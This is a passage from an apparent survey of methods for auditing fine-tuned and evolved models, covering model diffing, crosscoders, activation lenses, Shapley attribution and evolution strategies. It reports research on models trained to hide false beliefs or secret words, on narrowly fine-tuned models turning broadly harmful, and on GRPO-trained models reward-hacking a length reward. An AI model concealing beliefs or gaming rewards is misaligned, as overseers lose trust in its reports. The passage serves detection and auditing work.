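Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. In the example, the first topic is (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which represents "cake" and "oven", and the second is (0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 0), which represents "code" and "bug". The first three rows of M are 2, 1 and 1.5 times the first topic, and the last two are 1 and 0.5 times the second. Real data don't fit this neatly, so the algorithm makes the squared error as small as it can. The auditor also has to choose the number of topics.

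Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts, and K = 100. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of those contexts, with an average change of 2.94 over all 30,000. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant token, rose in 20,179, with an average change of 0.67. Averaging the differences for each token gave noisy results or none, so the method uses counts instead.

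The factorisation also worked on a model fine-tuned on false facts about both baking and code comments. With five topics, one held baking words in English and Chinese and another held coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The other two grouped word endings and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. Auditors can therefore expect some topics to reflect the format of the training data rather than its subject.

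A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. They had then trained it to hide those beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of them in one pass, without any targeted questions. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where it doesn't belong. The tokens it found depended on the reference text. A multilingual corpus brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems brought out "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

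Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" among chemical elements, programming languages and stray digits, and still have to work out what the model believed about chocolate. Lists from other models contained similar clutter. For a model trained to love cats, "cats" came first and a meaningless scrap of code second. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data often raised pornographic words as well. A list made up mostly of irrelevant tokens suggests that the method has found little.

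Diff Mining requires both models to use the same tokens. It can work with log probabilities instead of logits, because the conversion shifts all the differences in a context by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. A service that returns only the five most likely tokens is a bigger obstacle, since the two models' lists may have few tokens in common.

### Amplifying the difference

Another way to use the probabilities is to generate text that exaggerates what fine-tuning changed. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, choose each token according to the score

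(1 + β) · log p(fine-tuned) − β · log p(parent),

where p is the probability that each model gives the token and β sets how far to exaggerate. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.20, while fine-tuning raised another from 0.01 to 0.04. The fine-tuned model would choose the first token five times as often as the second. With β = 1, the weights become 0.04/0.20 = 0.20 and 0.0016/0.01 = 0.16, so the two are almost equally likely.

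The models start from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", without the usual conversation markers. With so little context, the parent model doesn't strongly favor any continuation, so the fine-tuning has more influence on the output. The auditor doesn't have to suggest a subject.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on 20 models made by fine-tuning four parents on five sets of false facts. For each one, another language model read 50 generated texts and described what the fine-tuned model had learned. A grader scored the description from 1 to 5, with a 4 requiring at least two exact details, such as a name or a number. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models.

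Three of the four lower scores came from the largest parent, Qwen3-32B. Its average rose to 4.36 with stronger exaggeration and no limit on unlikely tokens. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tune the settings this way, but can try several settings and see which details recur.

The generated texts also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and the chair of a drug committee in another's. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and reused her across unrelated subjects. Such repetition could help an auditor trace where training data came from, but how often a detail appears in generated texts can mislead an auditor about how common it was in training. For the baking model, she appeared in 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of the generated texts.

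### The activation difference lens

An auditor with access to the weights can compare the two models' internal activity directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this with a method they call the activation difference lens (ADL), described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the middle layer's activity at the first five tokens of each. They then subtract the parent's activity from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences across texts at each position.

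ADL includes three ways to read the average difference. The logit lens uses the model's own last step to convert the difference into token scores. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and the auditor sees which word comes out. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activity while it writes. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists that never mentioned them. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". ADL can therefore expose a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data.

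In a test of ADL on 33 fine-tuned models, an agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. With the ADL results, the agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Exact facts are harder to recover. On the 20 models Brzozowski and colleagues used, ADL averaged 2.42 out of 5. It usually identified the subject but few of the details, and it took about 48 minutes per model, compared with 17 seconds for their method. An answer such as "this model knows about baking" is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't reveal which baking facts are false.

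The same idea works outside language models. *DriftScope* (Laria et al., 2026) compares how each word of a prompt guides the picture before and after an image generator is adapted.

### Crosscoders

ADL gives one average difference per position, which may mix several changes. A crosscoder tries to separate them into features. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once, with a single list z of feature strengths and a separate table for rebuilding each model's activity:

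parent's activity ≈ P z, fine-tuned model's activity ≈ F z.

Each feature i has a column in P and a column in F, whose lengths p and f show how much the feature contributes to each model. The ratio

R = p / (p + f)

is about 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for one found only in the parent and near 0 for one found only in the fine-tuned model. If p is 0.2 and f is 1.8, for instance, R is 0.1, and the auditor would examine that feature first.

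Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes. They are trained to reconstruct all of both models' activity with only a limited number of active features at a time. Features in constant use by both models take up this limited capacity, so a rare feature that matters only for, say, medical advice may be left out.

Crosscoders can also report differences that aren't there. *Insights* of this kind come from artificial data, where the true features are known.

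*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such test. Researchers had noticed that features labelled as belonging to one model were active at different rates from shared features. The same gap appeared in a crosscoder with 1,024 features trained on data with 700 true features, but not in one with 4,096 features trained on data with 450. Part of the apparent difference between models had therefore come from how the crosscoder was trained.

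Barez and colleagues describe another approach, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the parent and then adapts it in stages, changing the model and the data separately. If a feature shifts only when the model changes, fine-tuning is a more likely cause than unfamiliar text.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to find the narrow changes that ordinary crosscoders miss. It reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a penalty to the training:

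‖(b − a) − (F − P) z′‖²,

where a is the parent's activity, b is the fine-tuned model's and z′ is z with the shared features set to zero. The penalty is small only if the reserved features account for the difference between the two models. The training data also include answers that each model wrote to general prompts, because those answers tend to bring out what fine-tuning changed.

Kassem and colleagues tried Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models and examined the three features with the most lopsided ratios in each. They counted a success if steering along a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated the feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, while the best older crosscoder succeeded on six. By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have, but the results were similar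 without it.

In a model trained on false baking facts, one feature explained most of the change. Steering the parent along that feature changed its answer on whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F from a correct no to yes. The result was weaker for the cat-loving model. Steering its parent produced more text about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering them did not change the model's behaviour. An auditor can run the same check before trusting a feature that stands out. The method needs both models' weights and about 200 million tokens of text, so it suits a thorough investigation better than a first look.

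### Descriptions in plain language

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. The first describes the activity in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The rebuilt activity captured 60–80% of the variation in the original.

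In one case, the descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

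The descriptions also contain false details, because the training doesn't require them to be true. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such a tool the difference between a fine-tuned model's activity and its parent's. The tool had previously been given only the activity of single models, so they first tested whether it could describe the results of arithmetic on activity. They combined words as in "king − man + woman". The descriptions named the expected answer 80–87% of the time at the most informative position, and almost never mentioned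 the subtracted word.

They then tested the tool on models trained to conceal a secret word. It identified the word for most of them, often from activity at tokens before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. However, its descriptions included "book" for every model, whatever the secret word was. An auditor should therefore compare the descriptions with those from other fine-tuned models and discount anything that appears in all of them.

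Blasi Núñez and colleagues also compared methods on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. The grades, from 1 to 5, are averages of five runs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's internal activity. The agent in the last column had no such tools but could send both models up to five prompts.

| Fine-tuned on | ADL | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Prompts only |
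|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |

All three tools beat prompting on every model, but no single tool was best on all of them. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with the style of a text, such as "blog-style article", and mention its subject only in passing, so the agent that read them mistook the style for the main finding.

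A tool trained on the parent also stops working if fine-tuning changes the model too much. Such a tool worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B but not on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how much fine-tuning has shifted the model's internal activity before reusing the tool.

### Whether the test models are too easy

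Most of these results come from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, which may make the methods look better than they are. Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. When every training example is about baking, the model can learn a constant bias toward baking, whatever the input, and ADL detects this bias. Removing the bias made their models worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the bias, though in some cases the model then learned the intended content less well.

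Kocher and colleagues measured how detection changes with such mixing, using versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false baking facts and varying amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice as much as the baking text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the logit-lens form of ADL at every ratio, and an agent that received its tokens scored higher. Their explanation is that ADL needs one strong signal, while Diff Mining can pick up small changes among unlikely tokens. This is good evidence that some dilution is manageable, but it covers only one small model and one subject.

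A commercial model may have been fine-tuned on thousands of subjects at once, with no single theme to detect. The Gemini comparison by Kempf and colleagues is closer to that situation, and it found mainly changes in formatting and tone. Nobody knew what other changes existed, so it's impossible to tell how many the comparison missed. An auditor who finds nothing with these methods therefore has only weak evidence that nothing important changed.

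### Explaining the change itself

A list of differences between the two models doesn't explain why behaviour changed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good explanation of each model doesn't either. It proposes ten requirements for explaining the change. Among them, an explanation should start from a measured change in behaviour, identify an internal difference linked to it, show that this particular fine-tuning was responsible, and show that reversing the internal difference reverses the change in behaviour.

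A small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on bad medical advice illustrates this. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the parent recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A placebo, a copy of the parent fine-tuned the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change, so the drop came from the content of the advice rather than from fine-tuning itself.

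Next they looked at which words in a prompt influenced the answer. "Headache" had the most influence in the fine-tuned model, but the influence of "mild" had grown most compared with the parent, which suggests that the model had learned to play down symptoms. An auditor who examined only the fine-tuned model would have picked the wrong word, and would also have missed features that fine-tuning had weakened, because they were no longer prominent.

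The two models' internal activity differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the parent's activity into that layer of the fine-tuned model raised the fine-tuned model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Doing the reverse lowered the parent's rate by 18.3 points. Copying activity into an early layer had no significant effect. Ciaperoni and colleagues also traced one harmful answer to similar training examples, including one that dismissed possible heart-attack symptoms as anxiety or muscle strain.

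The swaps are much stronger evidence than a list of changed features because they test cause and effect, but the evidence is still partial. The confidence interval for the 11.8-point gain runs from 2.2 to 20.4, and the researchers measured recommendations by searching for key phrases. The swap also shows where part of the change takes place, but not how the layer produces it.

Behavioural tests can show that a model has become dangerous, which may be enough to decide not to release it. Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that comparing the model with its parent is still necessary, because tests alone don't show what to fix or what a later update might do. An auditor without the weights can meet some of their requirements, for example by using matched prompts, but needs the developer's help to obtain a placebo model and can't swap internal activity.

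### What remains unexplained when the parent is opaque

Even a well-tested account of what fine-tuning changed explains the fine-tuned model only in relation to its parent. Kassem and colleagues found a feature that controlled harmful behaviour in their misaligned models, and steering the parent along it made the parent behave harmfully too. Comparing the two models can't explain why the parent already had this tendency or how the parent turns the feature into a harmful answer.

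A layer where a change is found may still depend on other layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports tests that put the late layers of a fine-tuned model on top of either its own early layers or its parent's. In all five pairs of general models tested, with 4 to 32 billion weights, the late layers had a larger effect when they received input from the fine-tuned early layers. However, the late layers of a model fine-tuned for mathematics strongly favoured the right answers even with input from the parent's early layers. An auditor should test both combinations before concluding that a late layer contains the whole change.

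The comparison's most serious gap is that it misses what the two models share. If a loan model and its parent both treat applicants from one district as less reliable, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Subtraction also hides a backdoor that the parent already had. Comparing the parent with its own parent may help, but the chain ends at a model trained from random weights. That model has no parent, so the auditor has to explain all of it directly.

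## Taking an evolved neural network apart

Networks evolved from random weights have no parent model either, and evolutionary search can make them even harder to explain. Selection keeps any change that raises the score, even one an engineer would reject. If the simulator for a walking robot always uses the same floor friction, the gait can come to depend on that friction, and no one could tell from the scores.

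A mutation survives if it helps the network at the time, so a part added in a later generation may do nothing except correct an earlier one. Two parts may also do the same job, because a spare doesn't lower the network's fitness. Removing either one alone then has no effect, and a tester may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Thompson's tone detector

The classic case is an electronic circuit rather than a neural network, though both consist of many simple connected units. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used evolutionary search to configure a 10 × 10 corner of cells on a reprogrammable chip. Each cell combines signals from its four neighbours by a rule the search can change, and 1,800 bits describe the whole layout.

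The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacts in under five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

The search began with 50 random layouts, none of which could do the task. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the layout by how much its average output voltage differed between tones. The best layout went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of high-ranking layouts, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

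Thompson then traced every path to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires could affect it. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped each one, fixing its output at 0 or 1. If the score didn't fall, the clamp stayed. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed.

Some of those 32 cells had no connection through which they could influence the output. Clamping one of them, whose output no other cell used, badly damaged the circuit's behaviour. Thompson suspected that these cells acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours. A fully accurate circuit diagram would therefore have left out part of the mechanism.

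The clamping also exposed a general weakness of ablation. Clamping some cells in one corner individually had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but clamping all of them together caused a noticeable loss of performance. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The circuit worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. It also depended on the particular patch of silicon where it had evolved. When Thompson moved the layout to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but only 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

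Later analysis found that the unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and that interfering with the cells changes the signals' delays. It also found that the circuit is inactive while the input pulse is high, yet it responds correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. No one yet knows where the chip stores the length. Even without a full explanation, engineers can use the finding that each pulse resets the circuit to a fixed state, which makes faults very unlikely to build up over time.

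### Sharing the credit between parts

Clamping cells one after another finds a set of parts that is enough for the task. But if two parts can replace each other, the one that survives depends on which the program happened to clamp first. Removing one part at a time has a similar problem. *Causal localization of neural function* points out that single lesions reveal little about parts that interact.

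In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) developed a method that removes parts of a network in many combinations and divides the credit among them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Eytan Ruppin, one of the researchers, and colleagues later applied the method to evolved networks.

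Suppose a robot's controller has three neurons, A, B and C. An auditor switches on every possible combination and records how many metres the robot walks:

| Neurons on | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Removing neuron A from the full network cuts the distance by 2 metres, removing C cuts it by 10 metres, and removing B doesn't change it. But B is a backup for A, because when A is already off, removing B cuts the distance from 8 metres to 2.

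To find the Shapley values, the auditor switches the neurons on one at a time and credits each with the distance it adds. A neuron's value is its average credit over every possible order:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
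| **Average** | **2** | **1** | **7** |

The averages add up to the full 10 metres, and B now gets some credit. The same measurements show how much the contributions of A and B overlap. When C is on, adding A alone gains 8 metres and adding B alone gains 6, but adding both gains only 8 rather than 14, an overlap of 6 metres.

The number of tests grows quickly, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Thompson's 32 cells have about 4.3 billion, which would take some 680 years to test at five seconds each. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* notes that earlier versions of the method needed the network's full performance data, or at least an approximation. Auditors can instead sample random orders and accept some error. They can also treat larger units as the parts, as researchers did when they applied the method to a language model with 56 billion weights and removed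 whole blocks, called experts, rather than single neurons.

In *Neural Processing of Counting*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used the method on evolved agents whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and also analyzed how the neurons' activity changed over time. This second step is necessary because a Shapley value measures the size of a neuron's contribution but doesn't explain it. Neuron C's value would be 7 whether it set the rhythm of the robot's steps or only passed signals to the motors. The values also apply only to the test that produced them, so B might matter more than A on rough ground.

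### Explaining small controllers completely

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, and colleagues explained some evolved controllers almost completely by treating them as dynamical systems, which means working out how their activity changes from moment to moment. In these controllers each neuron has a state y that follows

τ · dy/dt = −y + w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ + I.

Here τ sets how slowly the neuron responds, and I is the input from the sensors. Each o is a neuron's output, which is multiplied by the weight w of its connection. That output is σ(y + b), where b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

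Take a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself with weight 8, and let b be −4. With no input, the state stops changing wherever

y = 8σ(y − 4),

which has solutions at about 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The middle one is unstable, since any small disturbance pushes the state away from it. The neuron therefore settles at 0.17 (off) or 7.83 (on). An input above about 1.07 removes the lower resting point and turns the neuron on, and it stays on when the input ends. Only an input below about −1.07 turns it off again. The neuron is a one-bit memory, and the analysis gives its exact switching points. Ablation would show only that the neuron mattered.

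In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (1999), Beer, Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher applied this approach to evolved networks of three, four and five neurons that controlled a simulated leg. They found groups of neurons that change together while the rest hold steady. Each group has several resting states. When one group settles into a new state, it pushes the next group out of its current state, and this sequence repeats to produce the rhythm of walking.

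This description fitted the ten best networks of each size, though their weights and connections varied widely. An auditor who compared only the weights could have mistaken them for unrelated solutions. However, the study concluded that, without other constraints, there is no compelling reason to expect larger circuits to divide into parts with separate functions.

Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analysed a 14-neuron network controlling an agent that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. The agent moved from side to side beneath each object before committing to catch or avoid it. Beer could explain this behaviour only by analysing the agent and the object together, because each movement changed what the sensors detected next. He swapped one shape for the other during the fall to find out when the agent became committed.

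These explanations of how a network works give testable predictions. But each extra neuron adds a dimension to the space of possible states. An analyst can draw the states of three neurons on paper, but with just 14 neurons has to study them in slices.

### Evolution strategies on a whole language model

Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies only on networks with up to a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used them to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to eight billion. They kept the usual update rule, which moves the weights by a score-weighted average of the random changes, but replaced the fitness F of each changed copy with

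Z = (F − average F) / standard deviation of F,

so changes that did better than average count positively and the others negatively. Earlier work on much smaller networks used 10,000 copies or more in each round. Qiu and colleagues used 30, with random changes of typical size 0.001 and a step size α of 0.0005.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. After 500 rounds, Qwen2.5-3B had improved from 10.0% to 60.5%. The same model reached at most 32.5% with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers from one model and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies did best on all seven models tested.

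Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found instead that GRPO did slightly better than evolution strategies on most tasks. On Countdown, GRPO brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 56.4%, compared with 53.0% for evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues had reached no more than 14.8% using GRPO with that model. A gap that large suggests the ranking depends heavily on how each team set up GRPO. Both studies still show that evolution strategies can teach a large model a skill.

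Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, unless training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to evolution strategies rewarding a neighbourhood of slightly different models, so that a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights scores badly. The result is a counterexample to the idea that evolution always finds the loophole, although the experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts.

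### What changes inside the model

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared the weights that the two methods produce. They used each method to train Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, and the two methods reached similar accuracy on each task. The table compares the finished models with the original. Distance is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, and effective rank measures how many independent directions a typical matrix of weight changes covers.

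| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Effective rank of the changes | 1,078 | 103 |
| General knowledge test | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
| Instruction-following test | +2.2 points | −1.3 points |

Most of the movement under evolution strategies is noise. If a weight has no effect on the reward, the 30 random changes to it mostly cancel out, but not exactly, and the remainders add up from round to round as a random walk. For a model with d weights, the expected distance after T rounds of N copies each is about

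α√(Td/N).

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 rounds per task on a model with about four billion weights. The formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. An auditor who tried to interpret the changed weights one by one would therefore spend nearly all their time on meaningless changes.

The useful part of the change is small, and the two methods change the model in almost unrelated directions. Models partway between the two finished ones still performed about as well as either, which suggests that most of the difference between them doesn't affect performance on the tasks.

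Other researchers undid some of the weight changes to find which ones produced the improvement. Park, Meyerson and colleagues used evolution strategies to train models to report whether they knew an answer (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, 2026). Copying only the largest 10% of the weight changes into the original Qwen2.5-1.5B gave about 75% of the improvement. They suggest that the model may have a specialised subnetwork for this skill. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found that four models kept most of their gains on reasoning tasks after the smaller weight changes were set to zero (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

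These results are weaker evidence for a special set of weights than they seem. In one of Ba and colleagues' models, the largest 7.5% of the weight changes account for about 41% of the total squared movement. In a pure random walk, they would account for about 37%. Keeping the largest changes therefore preserves much of the useful movement even if those weights have no special role.

The location of the largest changes is more informative. Ba and colleagues found that under evolution strategies they were mainly in the normalisation weights, which rescale a layer's activity, and in the attention components. Under GRPO they were in the weights that handle the model's input or output tokens. Hoy and colleagues also found that the normalisation weights departed from the random walk. Rounding may explain part of this. The two largest changes that Ba and colleagues report are exactly 3/256 and 4/256.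 A common 16-bit format stores numbers between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of 1/256, so a weight in that range must either stay the same or change by at least 1/256.

Researchers disagree about whether moving the weights this far damages other skills. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, a model's score on a common-sense test kept falling long after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, and ended about 10% lower. Ba and colleagues blame overfitting, since that evidence came from one model trained on 200 examples of one task. In their own runs, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did but generally preserved performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues' results were mixed, as the table shows. An auditor should test unrelated skills directly, because the distance the weights moved isn't enough to tell whether those skills were damaged.

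All these studies compare weights or outputs. No published study appears to have compared the features or circuits that evolution strategies and gradient-based training produce in a language model, so nobody knows whether the two methods give a model the same mechanism for a skill.

An auditor can still examine a particular model tuned by evolution strategies by comparing it with its parent. In Ba and colleagues' runs, the distance between the tuned weights and the parent's was at most 4.2% of the size of the parent's weights, which keeps the cosine similarity above 0.999, so tests that compare weights should still identify the parent. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity should work better here than a list of changed weights, although the published tests of these methods used models fine-tuned with gradients.

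### Evolution or size

Beer's walking networks show that evolution alone does not make a network unreadable. They came from a blind search with no plan for their parts, but with only three to five neurons, they could be explained almost completely. Large language models are hard to explain even when trained only with gradients. When evolution strategies fine-tune such a model, most of the difficulty comes from the original model and its size, and the search adds mostly meaningless changes.

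Thompson's circuit was small but hard to explain because the search scored layouts on a physical chip, so it could use effects that no circuit diagram includes. A network that evolves and runs in software has no such hidden physical effects, since its code and weights specify every operation. It can still depend on accidents of the simulator, such as the fixed floor friction. Gradient training also exploits accidental patterns in its data, but evolution needs only a score, so it can tune a system that nobody has fully described. An auditor should therefore find out which parts of the scoring setup the description leaves out, then change them by using a second simulator, another chip or a different temperature.

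Backups and tangled parts are harder to attribute to evolution, because networks trained with gradients have them too and evolution may either increase or reduce them. Mutations occur in every generation, so selection can favour designs that survive random damage, either because they have spare parts or because they rely on fewer parts. Thompson thought the second reason might explain why so few cells mattered in the tone detector. He attributed its lack of separate modules to an encoding that did nothing to favour them, and a search that rewards modularity may produce a design with clearer modules.

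To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same architecture from random weights with each method, at several sizes, and try to explain every result. Hoy and colleagues' comparison is the closest to this so far, but both of its models started as copies of a model that gradient descent had already trained.

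## Explaining evolved programs and learning rules

Some searches produce a program or a training rule instead of a network's weights. An auditor can read such a program line by line, but understanding it is often harder. In 2020, researchers at MIT built a system that generated 52,000 algorithms for making an AI agent explore its surroundings. The top two were entirely new, according to MIT CSAIL's *Automating the search for entirely new “curiosity” algorithms*. Martin Schneider, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people could read the algorithms, but to understand them the team had to "reason through each variable and operation and how they evolve with time".

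### Why readable code can be hard to understand

Much of an evolved program may do nothing. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved short programs that control how a neural network trains. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement. A big improvement may need several changes that are useless on their own, so the search let programs keep statements with no effect on the result. By the end of five searches, such statements made up about 70% of the total. This build-up, called bloat, misleads readers because dead code looks just like working code.

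Evolved programs also contain constants that nobody chose, whereas a programmer can usually say where a number came from. The best program that Chen and colleagues found includes the constant 0.4601978361606598. The search made its constants by drawing random numbers and multiplying them by random factors, so most of those digits probably mean nothing. An auditor has to vary the number to find out how many of its digits matter.

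A program may also work only for the inputs the search tried. Suppose a search for a formula that always gives a prime number tests candidates on every whole number n from 0 to 39. The formula n² + n + 41 passes all 40 tests, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The formula is easy to read, but few people would spot the failure by reading it.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem. They scored programs on small networks that trained in under 20 minutes, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. In half of 50 searches, the programs began early on to do worse on a larger test task, even though their search scores kept rising.

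### Programs written by language models

Language models now propose many of the mutations in this kind of search. An early example was FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024. They used it on cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

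FunSearch returned a program that builds the cap set. When the mathematicians read another of its programs, for a related problem, they noticed that certain groups of coordinates were interchangeable. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, a much smaller task, and improved the known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the idea to longer programs and more kinds of problem. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model then writes altered versions of some of the better programs, and the evaluator scores them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only correct, high-scoring programs go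 back into the program database, and that selection also preserves variety in features such as length and complexity.

Several open-source systems now work in a similar way, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. An outside auditor can rerun a search with an open system, although a second run may well produce a different program.

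Engineers have learned from these outputs too. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, used it to decide which machine in Google's data centres should run each job. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the evolved formula gives that machine the score

−(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two add up to at least 2, and reach that minimum when c = m, so they favour machines where the job uses up processors and memory in the same proportion. This helps to avoid machines that have run out of memory while their processors sit idle. Novikov and colleagues preferred the formula to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it. Still, this reading doesn't explain why all four terms should have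 equal weight.

Language models also give their programs meaningful names and comments, which random mutation never does. An auditor should check these against the code. In an example from *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), a language model wrote a penalty function, named it "log_clip_penalty" and added a comment that it could never be negative, which can be checked with algebra. The same conversation includes the reason "I should try to tanh the function", which doesn't explain why the change might help.

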